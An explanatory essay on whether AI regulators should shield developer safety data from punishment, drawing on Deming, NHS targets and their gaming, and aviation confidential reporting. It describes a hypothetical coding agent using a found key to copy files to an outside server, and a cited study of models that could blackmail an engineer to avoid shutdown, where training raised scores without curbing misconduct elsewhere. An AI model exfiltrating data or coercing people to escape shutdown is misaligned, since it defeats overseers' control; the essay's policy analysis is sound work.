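# Safety indicators for learning and for accountability: should AI regulators keep some developer safety data non-punitive?

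## The argument: how sanctions and targets change what a safety indicator measures

A safety indicator is a figure or record used to judge how safe an activity is, such as the number of falls on a hospital ward or the number of times an AI system did something its developer had forbidden. Organisations use such data both to find out what is going wrong and fix it (*learning use*) and to judge, rank, reward or punish a person or organisation (*accountability use*). According to an old argument, accountability use spoils learning use, because people who expect punishment or reward for what an indicator shows will change what it shows, and it then loses its value for diagnosing problems.

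A *frontier developer* is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, though each law defines the term differently. Suppose engineers at one leave a coding agent running overnight on an internal test. The agent finds an access key in a shared folder and uses it to try to copy files to an outside server, but a network rule blocks the attempt. This is a *near miss*, an event that could have caused harm but did not. The engineer who discovers it in the morning can write it up in full or close the ticket as a permissions fault. The company faces a similar choice when it decides whether to investigate and whether to tell a regulator. A full account would help the company, and perhaps its competitors, stop the next attempt, but it might also reach an enforcement lawyer, a plaintiff or a newspaper.

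US state laws on frontier AI already require developers to report one category of event, the *critical safety incident*. For much of what happens short of that, regulators depend on what developers choose to look for and write down. Keeping some of this data non-punitive would let developers hand it over without supplying evidence against themselves. Whether regulators should do so depends on how much more candid it would make developers and how much it would weaken regulators' power to enforce the law.

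### Deming on fear, quotas and red beads

W. Edwards Deming, an American statistician whose teaching helped to transform Japanese manufacturing after 1950, gave the argument its best-known form in *Out of the Crisis* (1986). Curious Cat's *Deming on Management* quotes his shortest version: "Where there is fear you do not get honest figures." The book's eighth principle for managers, as given in the Deming Institute's *fourteen points*, is to drive out fear so that everyone may work effectively. The eleventh is to eliminate factory-floor quotas and management by numerical goals. Iowa State University's *Deming's 14 Points*, a teaching summary, restates the eighth principle as a call for "open, two-way, non-punitive communication" and describes the loss from fear of reporting trouble as appalling.

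Deming also had a separate objection that would hold even if everyone told the truth. From the early 1980s, he demonstrated it with a game. Volunteers play workers in a factory that is supposed to make white beads. Each dips a paddle with 50 holes into a box of beads, a fifth of them red, and the red beads that come up count as defects. A foreman praises the workers with few red beads and scolds or dismisses those with many. According to the Deming Institute's *red bead experiment*, the game shows that it is a fallacy to rank people on past performance when the system they work in produced the results.

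Chance alone can produce a convincing but false ranking of workers. A paddle of 50 beads brings up 10 red ones on average, with a standard deviation of about 2.8. If six workers each dip once, the best and worst will typically differ by about seven red beads, even though skill has no effect. Deming plotted the results on a control chart, which has limits three standard deviations either side of the average. Here the limits are about 1.5 and 18.5, and results between them give a manager no reason to single anyone out. Reshef's *Tampering with a System vs. System Improvement* describes the usual managerial response as tampering, in which the manager reacts to chance events as if they had a particular cause and the adjustments add more variation.

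Ranking AI developers by incident count has the same problem, because the counts will often be small. Suppose two developers each have incidents at an underlying rate of four a year, independently of one another. In more than a third of years their counts will differ by three or more, and a league table would rank one as safer even though their underlying rates are the same.

It is less clear how far the rest of Deming's case applies to companies. James R. Martin's summary of the experiment records Deming's estimate that 94 percent of the variation in any system comes from the system, not from the individuals in it. This is a rule of thumb, and Neave (2022), in *Targets, Appraisals, Performance Indicators, Quotas, Specifications, Pay for Performance, Financial Incentives*, part of a course on Deming's teaching, mentions 85, 94 and 98 percent as figures people have suggested. More importantly,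 the lesson of the red beads is that the manager is responsible and the worker is not, since only management can change the system. A regulator that penalises a frontier developer is dealing with management, so the experiment is a good reason to protect an engineer but a much weaker reason to protect the company. The point about fear and honest figures still applies to both, because a company can fear a fine or a lawsuit as readily as an employee can fear dismissal.

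Deming objected only to numbers used for judgment, punishment or reward. Neave distinguishes these from numbers used for guidance and help, and from numbers that are facts of life, such as the profit a firm must make to keep the bank from closing it. The same figure can be used for guidance in one company and for judgment in another, depending on the style of management.

Health care researchers went further and argued that different purposes call for different data. Solberg, Mosser and McDonald (1997), in *The 3 Faces of Performance Measurement*, drew on work with clinicians in Minnesota to compare measurement for improvement, accountability and research. A team that wants to improve a process measures to choose a problem, establish a baseline and check whether the new process works. Outsiders who want accountability ask for outcomes that matter to them, such as complication rates or costs,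 but those figures seldom show how the outcome came about or what to change. Research measurement is usually too slow, expensive and elaborate for a single clinic that wants to fix something. On this view, a regulator that uses one incident form for every purpose has a design problem even if no one is afraid to fill it in. A count of serious incidents may be enough for accountability, but learning requires an account of how each incident happened, such as how the agent obtained the key.

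### Indicators under pressure

Campbell's law, stated in the 1970s by the American psychologist Donald Campbell, holds that the more people rely on a quantitative indicator for social decisions, the more it will attract corruption and distort the process it is meant to monitor. Goodhart's law, stated in the same decade by the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once an authority uses it for control. Candid's *Measurement Tension* recounts one of Campbell's examples, the American war on crime of 1968 to 1971, in which officials got results by downgrading the seriousness of the incidents they recorded.

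This can happen without fear, as an example from AI training shows. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, tested models in fictional dilemmas where they could, for instance, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. To reduce misconduct, the researchers first trained a model on thousands of invented scenarios much like those in the test. Examples in which the assistant simply declined to misbehave lowered the rate of misconduct from 22 to 15 percent. Examples in which it also reasoned about its values lowered the rate to about 3 percent, and a larger set of them lowered it to about 1 percent.

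This kind of training produced an excellent score but did not reduce misconduct on separate automated audits, which covered situations unlike those in the training data. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misconduct harder to detect without making it much rarer. They then trained on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice. This matched the improvement on the test with about a twenty-eighth of the data and did better on a broader audit. Two models could therefore earn similar scores but behave differently elsewhere, and only tests outside the training could distinguish them. The experiments cover one company's models and a finite set of audits, but they suggest a limit to non-punitive protection. Promising not to punish developers removes one source of pressure on an indicator, but it doesn't make a test reliable if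 developers train against it.

### Three effects of punishment

When an authority starts to punish what an indicator shows, at least three things can change. People may change the underlying conduct, which is what the authority wants. They may change what they report, by leaving out or relabeling events they know about. They may also look less, by no longer running the tests, reading the logs or asking the questions that would turn up events. The number of reports equals the number of events, multiplied by the share that somebody notices and by the share of noticed events that somebody reports. The table uses invented figures.

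| What happened | Events | Noticed | Reported |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Starting year | 100 | 50 | 40 |
| Conduct became safer | 50 | 25 | 20 |
| People reported less | 100 | 50 | 20 |
| People looked less | 100 | 25 | 20 |
| Conduct became safer and people looked harder | 80 | 60 | 48 |

A regulator sees only the last column. A fall from 40 reports to 20 is equally consistent with the danger halving and with it not changing. The last row shows a problem for anyone who sets targets, because a developer that has cut its incidents by a fifth and improved its monitoring reports a worse figure than before.

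The two bad explanations call for different remedies. An inspector can catch under-reporting by comparing a company's internal log with the reports it has filed, and a penalty for concealment gives the company a reason to keep the two consistent. Both measures do little about a company that has stopped looking, since its log contains nothing to conceal. Someone else has to look for the problems, for example by testing the model independently. Reduced looking also harms safety more than under-reporting does, because the company doesn't know about the problem either. Economists have modelled the incentive to look less as a firm's choice of how much to monitor itself when its findings may create liability.

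Conduct can also change for the worse. In *Distorting the System, Distorting the Data or Improving the System*, Hunter cites the management writer Brian Joiner's list of three ways to get a better figure: distort the system, distort the data, or improve the system. Hunter's example is a software team told to fix bugs faster. The team can distort the system by stopping all other development and patching each fault as narrowly as possible, or distort the data by not starting to time a fix until someone has filled in an approved form. Improving how the team writes software is usually much harder than either.

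Armstrong, Brewster and colleagues (2018), in *Taking the heat or taking the temperature?*, studied the NHS Safety Thermometer, a scheme whose designers wanted local teams to follow their own progress and insisted that nobody should use the data for blame. On a set day each month, staff across England's National Health Service recorded four harms among about 200,000 patients: pressure ulcers, falls, urinary infections in patients with catheters, and blood clots in the veins. The researchers spent about 115 hours observing in 19 care organisations and conducted 126 interviews. They found that staff still widely saw the scheme as a way of allocating blame. Staff had reason to see it this way, because the figures were public and policymakers had attached payments to the scheme, at first for collecting data and later for reducing harm.

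One community service, against the official guidance, recorded a fall at a patient's home only if a member of staff had seen it. A clinical expert described people reclassifying pressure ulcers as "moisture lesions", particularly where money was at stake. A senior manager complained that some hospitals took their census after making sure that patients had gone home that morning. The last two are interview accounts, and the study did not estimate how many harms went unrecorded. Some of the inconsistency was innocent, because nurses disagreed about how to grade an ulcer or which infections to include. The evidence is therefore better on what staff believed than on how inaccurate the figures were. But candour depends on what staff believe, and here publication, money and the memory of earlier schemes outweighed a sincere promise of no blame. An AI regulator that offered confidentiality for near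 misses while publishing a ranking of developers could expect a similar response.

### The case for consequences

The opposing claim is that data without consequences may change nothing. Bevan and Hamblin (2009), in *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*, observe that health services have produced many performance measurement schemes but evaluated few of them. The evaluations typically found little or no effect, which Bevan and Hamblin blame on the schemes' design. The schemes relied on providers improving voluntarily after seeing their own results ("change") or on users going elsewhere after seeing them ("selection"). England's hospital and ambulance targets, which were backed by sanctions, are the standard evidence that pressure can improve performance.

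Deming had little faith in measurement by itself. Deming (1989), in *Calidad, Productividad y Competitividad*, the Spanish edition of *Out of the Crisis*, repeats a remark that productivity measures are like accident statistics, which show that there is a problem but do nothing to prevent it. He proposed better management, assuming that managers who understood the system would want to improve it. He also believed that fear always leads to worse performance and padded figures. Baudin (2012) doubts this, calling the real-world record mixed and citing Soviet industry under Stalin, who in 1940 threatened to have a plant's managers shot if they missed a deadline.

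Both claims can be true, since sanctions can corrupt the figures but figures without sanctions can go unused. Much depends on who bears the harm. A factory that makes defective goods loses customers, so Deming's managers had a motive to act on honest data. A frontier developer may have to delay a release to remedy a near miss, while the harm from a real accident would fall mostly on other people. The developer would then learn from candid data what to fix, but would need some further reason to fix it.

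### Just culture and the forms of protection

One response is a *just culture*, a policy of not punishing honest error while still punishing recklessness and concealment. James Reason, a British psychologist who studied industrial and transport accidents, argued in the 1990s that people will report their mistakes only where they trust the organisation, and that a blanket amnesty would also lose their trust, because everybody can see that some acts deserve a penalty. David Marx, an American engineer and lawyer, later gave managers a rule for matching the response to the conduct. An *error* is an unintended slip, and the response is to console the person and repair the system. *At-risk behaviour* is a choice whose danger the person did not recognise or wrongly thought justified, and it calls for coaching. *Recklessness* is the conscious disregard of a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and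 it warrants punishment.

In the case of the coding agent, an engineer who accidentally left the key in the shared folder made an error. A team that had stopped reading the overnight alerts because they had always been false alarms was engaging in at-risk behaviour. A manager who knew that the agent had tried this before and ordered another unsupervised run was reckless. These cases look easy to classify because the description includes what everyone knew at the time. Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher who has written at length on just culture, objects that in practice somebody has to apply these labels, usually after the event and knowing how it ended. For Dekker, the important question is therefore who has the authority to decide which label applies. An engineer may trust a colleague who understands the work to make that decision, but distrust a prosecutor who uses the same labels.

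The other response is to restrict what people may do with a document. A *non-punitive channel* is a reporting route whose contents authorities may not use to punish the reporter, or may use that way only in listed cases. Lawmakers can build one from several rules, which affect the developer's report on its coding agent in different ways.

A *use restriction* bars an authority from using the report against the developer but lets it act on evidence it gets elsewhere, such as the same server logs brought by a former employee. An *evidentiary privilege* keeps other parties from demanding the report or using it in court, which matters most when the developer fears private lawsuits. A *public-records exemption* lets the government withhold the report from a journalist or competitor who requests it. The exemption does not by itself bar enforcement, so an agency can keep the report secret and still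 fine the developer based on it. A *safe harbour* removes or reduces the penalty if the developer meets stated conditions, such as reporting promptly and fixing the fault.

Each of these rules takes something away from a regulator, an injured person or the public. Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to notice *regulatory capture*, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees rather than the public. A developer that receives only one of the protections may be no more candid than before, because a jury can still see a report that the regulator has promised not to use.

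## Hospital and ambulance targets in England

Between 2000 and 2005, the government in England set numerical targets for the National Health Service (NHS), published ratings of hospitals and ambulance services, and put the managers of the worst performers at risk of dismissal. Scotland and Wales, which had gained control of their own health services in 1999, also set targets but did not attach these penalties. Deming's objection to quotas predicts padded figures and worse performance. Some of the English figures were padded, but much of the service improved.

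Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, call the regime "targets and terror" and compare it with Soviet production planning. It worked through yearly ratings of zero to three stars, given to hospital trusts (NHS bodies that each run one or more hospitals) from 2001 and to ambulance trusts from 2002. The ratings covered about 50 kinds of target but depended mostly on a few "key targets". Trusts with three stars gained more freedom from central control. The health secretary called the first 12 hospitals with no stars the "dirty dozen", and six of their chief executives lost their jobs. At one zero-rated hospital, nurses asked for changing rooms because people were accosting them in the street when they were in uniform. The government published the last ratings in July 2005.

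Three of the targets produced most of the evidence. Each measured a length of time, and staff could alter the figure at several points.

| Target | Clock starts | Clock stops | Ways to alter the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambulances reach 75% of life-threatening ("category A") calls within 8 minutes | Control room has the details of the call | A vehicle or approved first responder arrives | Start the clock late, change the call's category, retype the time |
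| Patients leave the emergency department within 4 hours (98% of them from December 2004) | Patient arrives | Hospital admits, transfers or discharges the patient | Hold patients in ambulances outside, admit them just to stop the clock |
| Nobody waits longer than a set maximum for non-emergency admission (18 months in March 2001, 6 months by December 2005) | Specialist decides to admit the patient | Hospital admits the patient | Add patients to the list late, suspend them, remove them |

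The trusts supplied much of the data, and nobody audited it systematically. Bevan and Hood call this the "audit hole". They suggest, but cannot prove, that ministers who wanted good news had little reason to look for false figures.

### The eight-minute ambulance target

The ambulance target predated the star ratings and had little effect for several years. Trusts were supposed to meet it by 2000–01, but 3 of England's 32 ambulance trusts did so that year. Under the star ratings, a trust that reached fewer than 65 percent of category A calls in time would get no stars. By 2004–05, 26 of 31 trusts met the target. Wales had the same target but lowered it when it was missed, first to 65 percent and then to 60. In the mid-2000s, services in Wales and Scotland were still reaching fewer than 60 percent of category A calls within eight minutes.

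Less urgent calls provide another comparison, within England's own ambulance trusts. The ratings included no eight-minute target for these calls, and *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* reports virtually no improvement in their response times. Only one trust reached 75 percent of them within eight minutes in 2000–01, and only one did in 2004–05. Better general funding for ambulances would probably have speeded up responses to both kinds of call, so the ratings are the more likely cause of the change in category A.

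But the ratings could have changed the recorded times without making ambulances faster. Inspectors from the Commission for Health Improvement, then the health service's inspectorate, found that staff at one service had "corrected" response times of more than eight minutes to show less than eight. They then examined data from every ambulance trust in England. The number of responses normally falls unevenly as response times lengthen, without a sharp break at eight minutes. Corrections of this kind create a break by adding responses at or just below eight minutes and removing them just above. Where a trust's data had such a break, the inspectors fitted a trend to the calls between seven and eight minutes, used it to predict the number between eight and nine, and compared the prediction with the recorded number. They concluded that about a third of trusts had made such corrections. One trust's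 data had a spike at every whole minute because staff had rounded their entries.

The inspectors estimated that the most dramatic corrections improved a trust's performance by at most 6 percent. Performance had risen by up to 20 percent since 1999, so Bevan and Hamblin conclude that the improvement was substantial. This is fair for the trusts that improved most, but corrections could account for all of a small gain at another trust. The method also detects only alterations that leave a spike in the distribution. It would miss a trust that started every clock 30 seconds late, because that shifts the whole distribution.

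Trusts could also improve the figure, without leaving a spike, by reclassifying calls. Each trust decided for itself what counted as life-threatening, and the share of emergency calls in category A ranged from under 10 percent to over 50. Staff at many trusts alleged that control rooms put a call in category A if an ambulance could get there in time, or changed the category afterwards. The inspectors found hard evidence of this only once. In 2006, however, after whistle-blowers came forward at one trust, a government audit found that 6 of 31 trusts had failed to record response times accurately. Some had started the clock late, and some had recategorised calls afterwards. Auditors then found that control room staff in Wiltshire had changed the times of nearly 600 category A calls between April 2005 and July 2006. The inspectors had already identified Wiltshire as one of the worst offenders,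 and its leadership had changed at least twice since.

Trusts could also meet the target honestly in ways that did patients little good. Some allegedly moved ambulances from the countryside to towns, where they could reach more calls within eight minutes. *Transforming NHS ambulance services*, a later review by the National Audit Office, which audits public spending, found that responses had become rapid but services were sending several vehicles to one incident, making millions of unnecessary journeys.

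### Emergency departments and waiting lists

Official figures for emergency departments improved just as sharply. The share of patients who spent more than four hours there fell from 23 percent in 2002 to 5.3 percent between April and June 2004. The inspectorate also surveyed patients, which provided an outside check. In 2002–03, 139 of 158 hospital trusts officially saw 90 percent of their patients within four hours, but only 69 percent of surveyed patients said they had been seen in that time. Two years later the official figure was 96 percent and the survey figure was 77 percent. Patients may misjudge how long they waited, so the survey does not establish the true figure, but it does suggest that waits got shorter and that the official figures understated them.

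Bevan and Hood list several ways hospitals produced the difference. Some drafted in extra staff and cancelled operations while performance was being measured. Some kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until the department could be sure of seeing them within four hours, which tied up ambulances that other people needed. A separate target required hospitals to give patients being admitted a bed within 12 hours, and some hospitals put trolleys in hallways and called them beds.

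Waiting lists for non-emergency treatment gave hospitals more room to adjust their figures. Hospitals kept an active list and a deferred list for patients who were not yet fit or available for treatment, and only the active list counted towards the target. Moving a patient to the deferred list paused the count of their waiting time. In 2002 the Audit Commission, which audited local health bodies, made spot checks at 41 trusts and found reporting errors at 19 and deliberate misreporting at three. Some of this began before the star ratings. A national audit in 2001 had found that nine trusts had improperly adjusted nearly 6,000 patient records, three of them for about three years or more.

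In the worst documented case of harm, a hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. Over two years, 25 patients lost their vision as a result, and this is probably an undercount. The case involved no false figures, and the harm came to light through the hospital's clinical incident forms, which were not used in the ratings.

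### England compared with Scotland

Bevan and Hood concluded in 2006 that nobody knew how much of the reported improvement was genuine. Economists then tried to measure it using records that did not affect the ratings.

Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2008), in *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care*, compared England with Scotland before and after the regime began. Scotland guaranteed a maximum wait of 12 months, but it neither published each hospital's performance nor threatened managers with dismissal. The method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in Scotland from the change in England over the same period. The result is the effect of the targets, provided the two countries would otherwise have changed in parallel. The study covered April 1997 to March 2004, except the transition year. It used 10 percent of non-emergency admissions in England, 50 percent of those in Scotland,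 and every emergency admission in both.

Relative to Scotland, the average wait in England fell by 13 days. The 90th-percentile wait, which only a tenth of patients exceeded, fell by 55 days. The patients admitted soonest waited about a day longer. English hospitals also admitted 11 percent more non-emergency patients than the Scottish trend would predict, so waits had not fallen because hospitals treated fewer people. Propper and colleagues found no fall in emergency admissions and no change in length of stay. England was spending more on health in these years, but adjusting for expenditure and need made the estimated fall in waits slightly larger.

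They measured each wait from the decision to admit a patient to the admission itself. Suspending a patient paused the official count of waiting time but could not shorten this interval, so the result is more trustworthy than the official figures. A companion study by the same team, *Did 'Targets and Terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (2008), looked at the share of people waiting more than 6, 9 and 12 months. Its comparisons varied between published and unpublished data, but England improved relative to Scotland in both.

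A second analysis, within England, found that hospitals improved their service and adjusted their lists at the same time. Propper and colleagues measured the pressure on each hospital by the share of its waiting patients who would breach the target unless it treated them that quarter. For each extra percentage point, an average hospital admitted about 40 more patients in the quarter, removed 14 more from the list and suspended 8 more. Some removals and suspensions are legitimate, since patients die, fall ill or get treatment elsewhere. But it is hard to see why those events would become more common as a deadline approaches.

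The study provides stronger evidence that the target did not increase deaths than that it reduced them. Deaths within 30 days of admission fell by 0.33 percentage points relative to Scotland, against an average of 1.7 percent, and deaths after emergency admission for a heart attack fell by 2.1 points, against an average of 15.8. Yet English hospitals under more pressure from the target had neither higher nor lower mortality than the others, so something else may have caused the fall. Propper and colleagues acknowledge that their measures cover only patients who were treated, which leaves out anyone a hospital struck off the waiting list and never admitted.

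The study also could not measure waiting before the decision to admit. Healthcare Economist's *Will a VA scandal happen in England* (2014) quotes a study by Marques and colleagues, which found that official waits fell drastically between 2006 and 2009 but total time in hospital care before treatment did not. Patients with short official waits had spent longer in a "work-up" period before they joined the list. Those years came after the star ratings, so the finding does not overturn the comparison with Scotland, but it is a reason to ask when any measured wait begins.

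### The four-hour target and deaths

The four-hour target remained in force after the star ratings ended, and the best evidence on it comes from that later period. In *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2018) studied 24.7 million visits to 184 English emergency departments between April 2011 and March 2013. The required share had dropped to 95 percent by then, but managers could still lose their jobs for missing the target. In 2011–12 a hospital that missed it in a given week paid about $300 for each patient who stayed longer than four hours, roughly twice what it earned from an average patient.

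The target applied everywhere in England and no systematic data existed from before it, so Gruber and colleagues had no patients outside the target to compare with. Instead, they estimated its effect from the spike in departures just before four hours. They fitted a smooth curve to the waits shorter than three hours or longer than six hours and forty minutes, which the deadline should not have affected, and used it to estimate how the waits in between would have been distributed without a deadline. They estimated that the target cut waits by 19 minutes, or 8 percent, for the patients it affected. The journal version, Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023), gives 21 minutes.

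The patients who left in the last hour before the deadline included both people who would have left by then anyway and people who left sooner because of the target. To measure the effect on deaths, the researchers estimated what share of these patients would have died without the target and compared it with the share who did. The death rate within 30 days was 0.4 percentage points lower than expected, a 14 percent reduction. After a year the reduction had shrunk to about 3 percent.

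The target also distorted medical decisions. The chance of admission rose by 4.6 percentage points, or 12 percent, but patients on average spent no more time in hospital and had no more procedures. Many of the extra admissions therefore seem to have been made only to meet the target. They helped to raise the cost of care over 30 days by about 5 percent. If the benefit lasts one year and brings no later costs, each additional year of life cost about $43,000.

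The fall in deaths was probably due to faster treatment rather than the extra admissions. Patients with the most dangerous diagnoses had the largest cuts in waiting and the largest falls in mortality, but their admissions rose no more than those of other patients. When wards were crowded, the target led to fewer extra admissions but reduced mortality by about the same amount.

Two facts count against the possibility that falsified times produced this result. The deaths came from national death records, which an emergency department cannot adjust, and nearly a quarter of hospitals missed the target by less than two percentage points and faced fines that a little more falsification would have avoided. A weaker point is the assumption that the patients whom staff hurried through were typical of those who would have waited more than four hours. If staff tended to hurry the healthier ones, mortality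 before the deadline would look low even if the target had saved nobody. The two groups were similar in age and in how many came by ambulance, and differed only slightly in sex. But these characteristics explain only 6 percent of the variation in who died, so comparing them could miss a difference in health that a doctor would notice. The direction of the effect is plausible, but its exact size is less certain.

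### What decided how much was real

In England, sanctions improved the service and corrupted the record at the same time, often in the same organisation. How well anyone could distinguish real improvement from false reporting depended mainly on whether somebody outside the trust held relevant data. No such data existed for ambulance response times. Inspections and whistle-blowers exposed the false entries, but some false recording continued for years afterwards. For hospitals, patient surveys, dated admission records and death records showed how much of the improvement was real, so the English case does not support a general law that sanctions destroy an indicator's diagnostic value.

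How closely a target measured what patients needed also mattered. A shorter wait for an operation is a benefit in itself, whereas an eight-minute ambulance response matters because it may save a life, and response time is only weakly linked to survival. Bevan and Hamblin cite Scottish data on cardiac arrest patients whom an ambulance crew saw within 14 minutes. About 6 percent survived to leave hospital, and the researchers estimated that reaching them in eight or five minutes would have raised this to between 8 and 10 percent. Counting the patients whose heartbeat returned would have revealed any English trust whose response times improved only on paper. The ratings included no such measure, so nobody can say how many lives the faster responses saved.

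Falsification did more damage to learning than to accountability. Figures that are a few points too high can still distinguish a trust at 50 percent from one at 75. But a dispatcher who wants to know why ambulances arrive slightly late needs accurate times for the calls that took between eight and nine minutes, and those are the times staff changed.

Removing the sanctions would also have had a drawback. Bevan and Hamblin describe an experiment in Wisconsin in which researchers published a ranking of hospitals on deaths and complications, gave a second group of hospitals their results in private, and gave a third group no results. The publicly ranked hospitals made significantly greater efforts to improve than either of the other groups. They did not lose patients to other hospitals because of the ranking, and their managers acted out of concern for reputation. The experiment cannot show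 whether the threat of dismissal added anything in England, but it suggests that confidential feedback alone is a weak incentive to improve.

A frontier developer's incident reports resemble ambulance times more than death records, because the developer detects each event, classifies it and writes the only account of it. A regulator that penalised high counts would therefore need to check them against outside data of a kind that was not available for ambulance times.

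## Confidential incident reports in aviation

Airline pilots often write the only account of their own mistakes. If a crew mishears an instruction and recovers in time, people outside the cockpit may not notice. Since 1975, aviation regulators have tried to obtain these accounts by promising not to punish people for what they write.

The American system began with a crash that a report might have prevented. In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia on its approach to Dulles airport, after the pilots and air traffic control misunderstood each other. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood air traffic control in the same way and narrowly missed the same mountain (NASA, 2021). The crew told their company, but there was no way to warn other airlines. According to *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997), the government's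 accident investigators then recommended that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, set up an incident reporting system.

### From the regulator to NASA

The FAA first collected the reports itself. Under its *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (1975), anyone involved in an incident had five days to send a report to a study group at the agency's headquarters. In return, the FAA waived disciplinary action against everybody involved, including people who had not reported. The waiver did not cover reckless operation, gross negligence, wilful misconduct, crimes or accidents. The form had a space for the reporter's name and a box to tick for anonymity, which the FAA promised only as far as the law allowed. The FAA had learned from an earlier programme for near collisions that people's willingness to report depended largely on whether it could keep their names secret.

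Although this was a broad amnesty, Reynard recalls in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* that the aviation community soon had misgivings about an enforcement agency collecting and using such sensitive data. Reynard directed the system that replaced the FAA's, and this is an insider's account rather than a comparison of report counts. The FAA asked NASA, which does aviation research but cannot discipline pilots, to receive the reports instead. NASA opened the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) in April 1976. In its first three months, according to Billings, it received 1,464 reports and sent out 130 bulletins about possible hazards. The FAA and others replied to 108 of these bulletins and were taking action on 70.

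### How ASRS handles a report

Suppose a controller clears a pilot to climb to 10,000 feet, but the pilot forgets to level off and reaches 10,600 before correcting the mistake. The current rules, set out in the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), allow the pilot to send NASA an account of what happened. Controllers, cabin crew, mechanics, dispatchers and anyone else who sees a hazard can also send a report. The form includes a strip for the reporter's name and contact details.

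NASA staff first check whether the report describes a crime or an accident. They send crime reports to the Justice Department and the FAA, and accident reports to the accident investigators and the FAA, with the reporter's name attached in both cases. The altitude mistake is neither, so the report stays with NASA. An analyst may telephone the pilot to ask why it happened. NASA then stamps the strip with the date, returns it to the pilot and keeps no copy. Analysts also delete names of people and companies and anything else that could identify the flight. NASA sends urgent warnings to the FAA only after this *de-identification*.

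The pilot gets two kinds of protection. One is a use restriction: a federal regulation bars the FAA from using the report, or information derived from it, in any enforcement action, except where it concerns a crime or an accident. The FAA can still act on evidence from elsewhere, such as radar data or a complaint from the controller. If it does, the pilot can produce the stamped strip and rely on a safe harbour. The FAA may still find that the pilot violated the rules, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if four conditions hold:

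- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or reveal that the pilot lacked the necessary competence.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- The pilot sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or within 10 days of when the pilot learned of it or should have.

A pilot found to have committed a violation cannot use the waiver again for an incident in the next five years, even if there was no penalty. Filing a report does not by itself have this effect. The wording of the last condition dates from 2011. AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, explains that pilots often first heard of a problem when an inspector called several weeks after the flight, after the original deadline had passed.

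Reynard considers the use restriction essential but thinks a reporting system could conceivably succeed without the waiver of penalties. The system's history gives this some support. In July 1979, after a dispute over whether reporters should escape penalties at all, the FAA narrowed the waiver. Reynard believes that keeping the broader version would eventually have ended both the waiver and the programme. Reports grew from about 3,000 a year at the start to 32,000 by 1997. Other things changed in those two decades, so the growth does not prove that reporters stayed as candid under the narrower waiver. But people kept admitting mistakes without a full amnesty, and Reynard found human error in more than 70 percent of the reports.

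### Review committees and flight recorders

NASA's distance from the airlines limits follow-up on reports. Its analysts are not allowed to check a report with anyone else, and once they have returned the identification strip, nobody can arrange retraining for the pilot. The waiver also binds only the FAA, so an employer that learns of the mistake can still discipline the pilot.

Airlines have since added their own programmes, which Aviation Week's *And the Grandparent of Safety Reporting Systems* traces back to ASRS. In an Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), employees report to their own airline under an agreement between the airline, the FAA and usually a union. A committee with a member from each reads the report, decides whether it qualifies for protection and agrees on a remedy, such as retraining. Crimes, drug or alcohol use, deliberate falsification and intentional disregard for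 safety do not qualify. If the members cannot agree on how to handle an apparent violation, the FAA's member decides. If the committee accepts the report, the FAA does not seek a fine or suspension, but it learns of the problem and has a say in how the airline fixes it.

US air traffic controllers got a similar programme, ATSAP, in the late 2000s. Most work for the FAA, so their regulator is also their employer. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, controllers never sent more than 1,689 reports a year directly to ASRS from 2001 to 2011. In 2010 they sent 8,474 to ATSAP. ASRS officials told Rosenkrans (2012) that the reports had also become more candid and detailed. The new programme may have been easier to use or better publicised, so the committee may not explain the whole increase. Still, the increase counts against the idea that people will confide only in a body with no connection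 to the regulator.

Under Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA), an airline collects data from the recorders on its routine flights, so the programme does not depend on anyone's willingness to report. Software flags events such as an approach that was too fast or too steep. The airline's team reviews the results, and usually only a pilots' representative can find out who was flying. The FAA receives combined data without names. Its rules bar it from using data from an approved programme against the airline or its employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts. Because the recorders cover safe flights as well as unsafe ones, the airline can calculate how often a problem occurs.

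These FAA promises do not bind courts, and judges have disagreed about whether people suing an airline can obtain its ASAP reports.

### The Danish law of 2001

Some of the clearest evidence on how protection affects reporting comes from Denmark, where the aviation authority had to disclose the contents of incident reports in 1997 under the freedom of information law. Christensen, an official of that authority, records in the presentation *Learning from Incidents* (2007) that there were half as many reports in 1998 as in 1996. Public disclosure was enough to deter people from reporting, even though the law on penalties had not changed.

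By 2000, controllers were also failing to report losses of separation, in which aircraft come closer together than the rules allow. SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024) attributes this to fear of sanctions, especially among controllers who were partly to blame. The chairman of the controllers' association described the problem on prime-time television, and a parliamentary committee asked for an explanation. Parliament unanimously changed the law in 2001.

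The new law requires pilots, controllers and aircraft mechanics to report listed kinds of incident, and they can be fined if they don't. A person who reports within 72 hours cannot be prosecuted or disciplined over the incident, unless it involved an accident, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse. The reports are exempt from freedom of information requests, and an official who leaks one commits an offence. An employer may still retrain a controller or remove one who is no longer competent, but not as a punishment.

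The law also gives people a reason to report a mistake before they know whether anyone noticed it. If a pilot reports a controller's mistake, the controller keeps the immunity only by reporting it too.

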